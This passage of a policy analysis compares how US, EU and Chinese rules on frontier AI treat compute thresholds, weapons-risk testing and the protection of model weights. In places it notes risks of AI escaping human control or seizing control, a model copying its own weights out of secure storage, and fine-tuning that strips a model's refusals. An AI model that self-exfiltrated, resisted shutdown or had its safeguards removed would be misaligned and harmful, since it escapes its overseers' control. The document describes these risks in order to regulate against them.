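The order and the Diffusion Rule both used training compute to decide which models to cover. The main advantage of this measure is that developers decide how much compute to use before training begins, whereas officials cannot test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. Companies can also calculate their compute use, and regulators can check it. Training a model large enough to be covered takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, so few companies can do it and small ones are unaffected.

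BIS argued that compute is a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. A model's performance depends largely on its size, the amount of training data and the computation used, and for a given design more computation generally produces a better model. BIS added that it would consider better measures if any appeared. Omaar (2024), writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, questioned the reliance on computing thresholds.

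One problem with a fixed threshold is that model designs change. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take an eighth as many three years later, and the model would no longer trigger a report. The order addressed this by having Commerce update the thresholds. But BIS also expected more companies to cross them as the industry grew, and suggested that updates might limit the number. That would mean raising the thresholds, while better algorithms are a reason to lower them. Regulators would therefore have had to choose between missing some capable models and collecting reports on many harmless ones.

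Small specialised models are another problem, which the lower biological threshold only partly addressed. It applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, but the order does not define "primarily". A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would probably be 50 times over the threshold if biological sequences made up 60% of its data, but probably 20 times under the general threshold if they made up 40%, even though it might be just as capable in biology. Models trained on chemical compounds had no special threshold, although BIS itself gave them as an example of a possible weapons risk.

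A model can also improve after its initial training. Both BIS rules partly accounted for this by counting later training, such as fine-tuning, towards the total computation. They did not count the computation a model uses to answer a question, although developers can get better results from the same weights by letting the model work longer or try several times. Reports on large clusters would show who could do this at scale, but someone working on one weapon does not need a cluster of that size.

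Supporters of a compute threshold can reply that it only needs to identify which developers the government should question, and that tests can then show which models are dangerous. This is a good defence of the order, because a company that crossed the threshold by mistake would have had only a few hundred hours of paperwork. It works less well for the Diffusion Rule, under which officials would normally have stopped a developer from sending its weights to companies from most countries, whether or not anyone had tested the model. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

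### What existed when Trump revoked the order

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The revoked order had been in force for less than 15 months.

By then Commerce had surveyed the developers, and Homeland Security had written its CBRN report. Commerce had also published a report on open-weight models in July 2024, as the order requested, and BIS later cited it when exempting such models from export controls. But the regular reporting duty was still only a proposal when AGORA recorded it two months earlier, and developers still had no general duty to test for weapons risks or to protect their weights to any particular standard.

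The national security memorandum was less than three months old, and the earliest deadline for its nuclear tests was 21 February. Revoking the order did not automatically cancel the memorandum or the Diffusion Rule, which were separate documents. Later in January, Trump's Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

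## 2024 to 2025: the EU sets duties for models with systemic risk

The EU already had a statute with duties for developers of large models when Trump revoked the US order. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The US order had only required developers to provide information, whereas the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks and protect the models.

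### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model only loosely. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) give developers a test that is easier to check. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

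The rule has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. Nor is a model that can only play chess or predict the weather. By the same reasoning, a tool that designs proteins but cannot write text would fall outside the rules, although the Commission's examples do not include one. The Commission could not add it to the systemic-risk class either, because that class is only for general-purpose models. The US order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but the EU's model rules have no equivalent.

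The duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model through an app, a programming interface or a download counts as placing it on the market. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research would probably fall outside the rules, as it would in China.

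### The presumption at 10^25

Under the current text of the law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 operations. By the usual estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters passes that threshold after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens.

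*Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers set aside computing power before training starts, so under the guidelines they should estimate how much they will use before the main training run. The Commission may therefore learn about a model months before anyone can test it.

The estimate may be off by up to 30%. It includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer later discarded. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer transfers to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a parent model, then 2 × 10^24 to generate data with it and 3 × 10^24 to train a smaller model. The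 smaller model's total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, though it may have many of the parent's abilities.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to prove that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, for instance with benchmark results well below those of the leading models. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because a model with good filters still has the dangerous abilities and its provider has to manage them. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

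Because the comparison is with "the most advanced models", the standard rises over time. A model slightly above 10^25 operations might have been at the frontier in 2024 but far behind it two years later, when its provider would have a better case that it does not pose systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It could use this power on the distilled model in the example. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models.

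### Duties for all models, and the limit of the open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. These duties mainly concern transparency, and none requires the provider to test for weapons risks.

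Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model without paying, and it can't limit the number of users. It can include a proportionate ban on uses that endanger public safety, so a developer can prohibit weapons work and keep the exemption.

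The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. It exists because publishing a model already gives outsiders much of the information they need, but publication does not make a capable model less dangerous. Providers of models with systemic risk therefore have all the ordinary duties as well as the additional ones, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

Those additional duties are in Article 55, part of which appears in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The provider must:

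- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, lists CBRN risks among those that need attention, including "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered". Articles 51 to 55 do not mention weapons. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. A provider reading only the Act would know that it had to address systemic risks, probably including CBRN weapons, but not which tests to run or which attackers to keep out.

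### When someone else changes the model

Under the guidelines, a company that retrains another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, a third of the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

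Few modifications are this large. If a model with 100 billion parameters took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, someone who retrained it would become its provider only after using more than 10^25 operations. Retraining it on ten million tokens of harmful examples, which might be enough to remove its refusals, would take about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of that threshold.

The one-third threshold protects small companies from rules meant for large developers, but it also means that someone who strips out a model's safeguards will rarely have a provider's duties. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that removing safeguards alone significantly changes the systemic risk. Requiring the original developer to plan for such changes before release is a more reliable protection.

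### The Code of Practice, from risk to release

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a detailed procedure for complying with Article 55. The Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, and published the Code on 10 July 2025 after nine months of work. CSET's article on the Code describes the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models (CSET). The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a provider has complied with the Act.

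A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will judge and manage risks. The signatory must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before launch. It then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

Every signatory must examine four risks:

- **CBRN:** the model could enable attacks or accidents involving these weapons or materials.
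- **Loss of control:** people could become unable to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The CBRN category covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the harm they could do. It includes every stage from designing a weapon to acquiring and using it. A signatory must consider how the model would help experts as well as novices, so it cannot dismiss the risk by showing that novices still fail in the laboratory. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or democratic processes.

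For each of the four risks, the signatory divides possible model capabilities into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It decides in advance which safeguards each tier requires. For example, a company might use three CBRN tiers. In the first, its model is no more useful than a search engine. In the second, it saves trained biologists substantial time, and in the third, it lets novices do work they could not do before. If tests place a new model near the top of the second tier, the company has to consider whether the model is more capable than the results show. The Code requires a safety margin for such errors, so the company may have to apply the third tier's safeguards.

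The company can continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment. The Code requires companies to test models for weapons risks but lets each company propose the level at which a CBRN risk becomes unacceptable. China's filing standard sets exact pass rates but has no weapons questions. The Code's flexibility makes sense while testing methods are changing quickly, but two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

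### Tests and outside assessors

The evaluations must use state-of-the-art methods and try to bring out everything the model can do. Testers must be at least as good at getting help from the model as the attackers the company is worried about. Where appropriate, they also need access to a version with few or no safeguards, because a refusal could hide a dangerous ability. Separate tests check whether the safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them or remove them through further training.

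The Code suggests testing models with question sets, attacks by expert testers and "human uplift studies", which compare people working with and without the model. It also lists substitute tests for classified subjects, which would include parts of nuclear weapons work. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field.

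Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a company that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone suitable. The company can still launch the model but must account for the added uncertainty. This exception could weaken CBRN testing in particular, since few organisations have the necessary expertise.

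The second exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with an earlier one. It must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and present no materially new risk. If the earlier model was on the market before 10 July 2025, it need not have gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This saves companies from repeating tests on minor versions, but it treats some older models as safe without the evidence that the Code requires for new ones.

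After launch, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, except for any model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### Reports, responsibility and incidents

The company puts its evidence into a Model Report for the AI Office, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what could invalidate that judgment. It includes the relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It also includes any available reports from outside assessors and security reviewers, and must describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. The company updates the report at least every six months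 for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something seriously undermines its reasoning.

A company must send the AI Office the report by the day of launch. If it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report without delay, it may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late. The Code therefore does not give the Office time to approve a model in advance. The company decides whether to release the model, and officials may read its reasons after the public has started using it.

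The Code separates four responsibilities within a company: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that these arrangements are effective. A company could comply, for example, by putting a board committee in charge of oversight, making research or product managers responsible for the risks they create, and having an executive who runs neither research nor products monitor them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on this division of roles because it was the part of the commitment that most needed clarification.

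Signatories also accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must also report an incident if it has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
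| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An attempted biological attack that failed before it hurt anyone, which the Code calls a "near miss", would not necessarily have a reporting deadline, because most of the categories depend on actual harm. The company would have to consider the near miss when reassessing its model. It could also be a reason to update the Model Report, but the company would only have to send that update within a "reasonable" time.

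### Protecting the weights

Each signatory sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences must stop. At a minimum, these include insiders and capable outside groups that do not work for a state. The Code describes such a group as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group has substantial attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

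This standard covers serious criminals but is well below what would be needed to stop the best-funded state operations in RAND's study of weight theft. A signatory must also include any "other expected threat actors", given what its current and future models can do. A company with one of the world's strongest models would struggle to argue that no foreign intelligence service was interested. Still, the Code leaves that judgment to the company and does not set a separate standard for resisting states.

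The required measures are much more specific than the Act's reference to "adequate" protection:

| Danger | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Outsiders enter the network | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, filtering of suspicious email, monitoring of all devices |
| Someone copies the weights | A register of every place that holds them, alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, at least 256-bit encryption in storage and transit |
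| Someone reads the weights while the model runs | Decryption only in temporary memory and, where appropriate, hardware that shields data during processing |
| Internal software leaks the weights | Access only for approved people and programs, checked at least every six months; security reviews of the code |
| An employee or contractor steals them | Background checks, staff training, integrity tests, few people with direct access |
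| The model copies itself elsewhere | Isolated environments for running the model and its code |
| Someone sabotages training | Checks of the training data for signs of tampering |

Unusually, the Code defines insider threats to include hostile operations by AI models as well as by staff. One danger is that a model might transfer its own weights out of secure storage.

The company must also test its defences by simulating attacks and rewarding people who find vulnerabilities. It can replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective if it explains the change in its Model Report. It can also phase in protections as a model becomes more capable.

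A developer that plans to publish its model's weights must protect them until publication. These security commitments then no longer apply, but the developer's other safety duties continue. Before publication, it must consider whether the safeguards would survive retraining by users, and the Code suggests delaying the release of weights or starting with vetted users. The Code also mentions recalling a model as a possible response to unacceptable risk, but a recall would not work for published weights.

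A closed model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model. The US Diffusion Rule had a similar exemption, on the ground that nobody would need to steal the weaker model. The EU exemption also covers tampering, which this reasoning does not justify, because a hidden backdoor could harm a model's users even when a better open model exists. Article 55 has no such exception, so a company that relied on the exemption to ignore tampering could still have difficulty showing that its protection was adequate.

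### Who signed, and what the objections amount to

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on the list. Many signatories are small firms without a systemic-risk model, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of the safety chapter's reach. But the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

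Meta publicly refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, because the Code covers outside evaluators, background checks and the division of responsibility among executives, none of which Article 55 mentions.

The Code addresses this criticism by citing the articles each commitment is meant to implement and by letting companies use other methods if these produce equal or better results. Companies can also decline to sign, but they are under some pressure to do so because the guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's and warn that they may face more requests for information. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that rejects the Code must work from the Act alone, whose requirements are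 far vaguer.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were doing voluntarily. Where a company already had a practice the Code called for, the Code mainly made the company accountable to a regulator for keeping to it.

The drafters share some of the industry's concern about the number of companies covered. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said they wrote it for about five to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. They also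 wanted regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, and an AI safety unit of 100 people to supervise the companies. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure.

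## September 2024 to early 2026: weapons risks enter Chinese frameworks

Chinese officials first dealt with weapons risks at any length in documents that have no legal force, whereas the EU's Code of Practice is backed by a statute. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), published on 9 September 2024, addressed these risks while the committee was dropping them from GB/T 45654-2025, its standard for public AI services. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing, covered a version 3.0 in September 2026.

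No authority can punish a company for ignoring the frameworks, but they have some influence because the CAC guides work on them and TC260 uses them to plan its standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that Alibaba, Huawei and many of China's leading experts on AI policy and testing contributed to version 2.0.

### What changed between the two versions

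The table compares TC260's English text of version 1.0 with version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer are the source of the short quotations from version 2.0.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AI could lower "the capability requirements for non-experts" to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of the same weapons; names extremists and terrorists |
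| Weapons data in training | Developers should exclude it | Same advice |
| Open models | Flaws in a foundation model can pass to "downstream models"; no warning about open release | Flaws can also spread from open-source models, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models" |
| Response to those flaws | Protect models from tampering while they run | Strengthen the assessment of flaws that pass from one model to another |
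| AI escaping human control | AI might attempt "to seize control from humans" | Same risk, possibly after a sudden leap in intelligence |
| Response to loss of control | Emergency measures in key sectors | Humans keep "final decision-making authority"; "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations |

The weapons passage in version 1.0 closely resembles the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Biden's 2023 order. Both refer to "non-experts" who "design, synthesize, acquire" and use weapons, and then to cyberattacks on "a wide range of potential targets". The Chinese text adds missiles but leaves out radiological weapons, so it does not cover the full CBRN category used in the United States and the EU.

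In version 2.0, "loss of control" over weapons knowledge means that it spreads to people existing controls are supposed to keep it from. According to the explanation translated by Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, developers train models on broad collections of data that may include the basics of these weapons, and some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Sheehan and Singer call this explanation perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civil and military uses.

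The change on open models is larger. In version 1.0, TC260 treated open-source release as a way to make China less dependent on foreign suppliers. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open weights, although they find its response unsatisfying. Researchers at Alibaba's research institute had already warned in a March 2025 essay that open weights increased the risk of CBRN misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). They proposed judging an open model by the danger it adds beyond that of closed models.

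### Filters, tracing and emergency switches

Filtering the training data suits Chinese developers, many of whom release their weights, because the protection stays with the model. But it is hard to do thoroughly, since ordinary chemistry and biology texts contain much of the same knowledge. Filtering also doesn't prevent a search tool from supplying documents that were excluded from training, and version 2.0 identified retrieval as a route to weapons knowledge.

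Version 1.0 also advised companies to remove features that users might abuse and to trace the "end use" of AI systems to prevent people from using them to make weapons of mass destruction. Neither tracing nor the emergency switches in version 2.0 would work on a downloaded copy of a system.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* concluded that the technical measures in version 1.0 largely lacked provisions aimed at frontier risks. This is a little unfair to the weapons section, which had two specific measures, but neither covered how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

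The first version treats model security mainly as a commercial matter. TC260 lists theft of a model's parameters and insertion of backdoors among the risks, and names infringed intellectual property, leaked business secrets and unreliable output as the consequences. It does not connect theft with weapons, a concern that was one of the US government's reasons for controlling exports of model weights four months later. TC260 advises developers to follow secure development standards and protect the training environment, for example by encrypting data, but does not specify which attackers they should be able to stop.

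### Five levels of risk

Version 2.0 introduced a scale for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, gives the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on where and how widely people use the AI, and on how intelligent it is. The drafters want sector regulators to adapt the scale to their own fields.

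If a shop used a model to answer questions about deliveries and a hospital used the same model to suggest diagnoses, the hospital's system would presumably receive a higher grade, because its mistakes could injure patients. The grading system fits weapons risks less well. If the model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a user might get that information from the shop's chatbot as easily as from the hospital's. A powerful general-purpose chatbot could still receive a higher grade because of its intelligence and scale, but no grade creates a legal duty.

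Version 1.0 had proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". This was closer to the American and European thresholds, but TC260 did not give a number. At the end of 2025, China's filing procedure still depended on whether a service could influence the public.

### From frameworks to standards

In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan of 24 current and future standards to put version 1.0 into practice. Concordia AI found standards on misuse for cyberattacks and plans for others on loss of control, alignment and risk grading, but mentioned none on CBRN weapons. A committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published its own draft plan in March, with standards due in two to three years.

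Follow-up work came even faster after version 2.0. A guide on responding to AI emergencies came out on 22 September, seven days after the release, and three days later TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. The guide has four levels of severity, tells companies to report significant incidents to regulators and covers data leaks, attacks and tampering with models. But according to *AI Safety in China #23*, cyberattacks are the only dangerous misuse it mentions.

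### What 17 companies promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to appoint someone responsible for AI safety, set "safety risk baselines" and have expert testers try to break their models before each release or update. They also promised "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", without defining them.

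The text does not mention weapons. For large models, it prioritizes testing general abilities and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. Companies must simulate attacks to look for weaknesses in their infrastructure, and must encrypt "operational data" to protect business secrets and users' privacy. The text includes no separate promise to protect model weights.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, noted strong similarities to the commitments that AI companies from several countries had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Concordia AI pointed out that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on defining when a risk becomes critical. This matters because a company that has not decided how much help with a weapon is too much has no clear point at which it must hold a model back.

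The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other signatories reportedly disclosed how they had carried out the commitments. These were the companies' own accounts, and the commitments do not require an outside audit.

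*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, is more sceptical. It reports that the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had not fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese commitments. DeepSeek's absence may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the new document may have been only the alliance's plan for future work, which no company had yet been asked to sign.

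### A network in place of an institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, and its founding members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT.

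The network claimed the government's backing, but officials had not publicly endorsed it when Concordia AI reviewed the launch, and its ability to test models was unclear. By September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected a new international AI organisation proposed by China to replace the network as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still found in mid-2026 that China had no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks, so no Chinese agency had a clear mandate to test for the dangers described in the frameworks.

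### Whether older laws reach AI models

China already had binding laws on the weapons themselves. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, prohibits developing, making or acquiring biological weapons and regulates risky biotechnology research. Someone who used a chatbot to help make such a weapon would break this law, but it does not mention AI models, and nothing in it clearly requires the chatbot's developer to test for this danger beforehand. The law may apply more directly to developers of specialised tools for designing proteins or viruses, because that work could itself count as biotechnology research. Even then, it focuses on biological research and materials and has no rules for releasing a model.

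Export controls could reach further. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers technology and related data as well as goods. The State Council's regulations on dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses, took effect in December 2024. An exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows, or should know, that the item may be used for weapons of mass destruction.

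A Chinese company that sold the weights of a chemistry model to a foreign buyer it suspected of making nerve agents would probably need a licence. It is much less clear that this rule would apply if the company published the same weights for anyone to download, because there would be no particular buyer to suspect. In version 1.0, TC260 told developers that providing models abroad "should comply with export control requirements", but did not explain which models those requirements covered.

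### The arms control white paper

On 27 November 2025, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that describes the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". In *AI Safety in China #24*, Concordia AI says it believes the white paper was the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight this danger. The white paper also calls for reducing the "proliferation risks" of military AI, but its sections on nuclear and biological weapons do not mention risks from AI.

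The emphasis on chemicals may reflect diplomacy more than a ranking of the dangers. The white paper highlights a recent workshop on AI and chemical safety that China co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the global ban. Like the frameworks, the paper creates no duties for developers.

Three days earlier, CAICT had published a 58-page report on AI safety that did not discuss CBRN risks, even though CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. The report gave loss of control medium-to-low priority because CAICT considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT also said that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

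### A preview of binding rules or a signal

Sheehan and Singer argue that version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. They believe its main audience is domestic, partly because officials released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later. They compare it with NIST's voluntary AI risk framework in the United States, but expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster. They recognise that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that this is unlikely to change.

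Geopolitechs sees the first framework as a "toolbox" that prepared for more detailed rules, but notes that the CAC has not hurried to issue new binding rules since its measures on generative AI. On this view, annual updates let the regulator keep its influence without legislating. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says that Chinese rules do not require regular adversarial testing of frontier models and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

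Some Chinese scholars want the government to have much stronger powers. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed letting the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law yet.

The labelling of AI-generated content is the best example for Sheehan and Singer's reading. TC260 called for labelling rules in version 1.0 of the framework, and labelling standards were in effect about a year later. But the CAC published its draft labelling rules only five days after the framework, and a labelling standard had existed since 2023, so the framework probably described a policy already under way.

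By early 2026, no comparable draft on weapons had appeared. The standard for public AI services that officials finished seven months after version 1.0 contained no weapons test. Chinese regulators and their advisers take these risks seriously enough to include them in the frameworks, and the link to standards lets them act quickly. But including a risk in a framework has not reliably predicted whether companies will have to address it. A project to draft a standard for weapons testing would be much stronger evidence that binding rules were coming.

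## January 2025 to May 2026: US repeal, a biosecurity order and state laws

President Trump replaced Biden's order on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking it. Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to identify agency actions under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and suspend, revise or rescind them where the law allowed. Three presidential advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. The new order does not mention weapons or model weights, and it places no duties on developers.

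The reporting duties Biden had imposed were therefore not immediately replaced. Over the next 16 months, the federal government relied on developers to volunteer their models for testing and tried to tighten control over synthetic DNA. State legislatures wrote the binding rules for developers.

### What the AI Action Plan proposed

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July 2025. Much of it is about removing regulation, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. It consists of recommendations to federal agencies, and the law firm McDermott, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, describes its goals as nonbinding. The recommendations on weapons and security are these:

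| Subject | Recommendation | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons risks | Test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers | CAISI, with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks |
| Foreign models | Look for backdoors, other vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems used in the United States | CAISI and national security agencies |
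| Synthetic DNA | Make federally funded research institutions use suppliers that screen orders and customers, and enforce this | Agencies that fund research |
| Suspicious DNA customers | Create a way for suppliers to share information about them | The White House science office, with industry |
| Security of American models | Help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies |
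| Government data centres | Write technical standards for high-security AI data centres | Defense, intelligence agencies and NIST |

The first recommendation covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as explosives. But it concerns "frontier" systems. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* points out that most of these are large language models, whose biological risks differ from those of specialised biology models. The plan has no equivalent of the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biology models.

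The plan offers developers help with model security but sets no minimum standard for protecting weights. Government data centres are to resist the most capable state attackers, but private companies, which hold nearly all the frontier weights, can choose how well to protect them. The plan also encourages companies to release open-weight models, and does not specify what to do if tests find that such a model could help someone build a weapon.

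In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, another law firm, Steptoe, expected at least some new regulation to follow on national security grounds. The federal government imposed none on frontier developers for the next ten months.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The plan gave most of its testing work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Commerce Department had turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that national security had too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI's remit still included testing for dangerous capabilities, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. It did not list nuclear or radiological risks. Biden's national security memorandum had assigned those to the Department of Energy, which can use classified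 information.

CAISI also took on the job of comparing American models with those of rival countries, and has since tested several Chinese ones. It is also supposed to guard against what the department called burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

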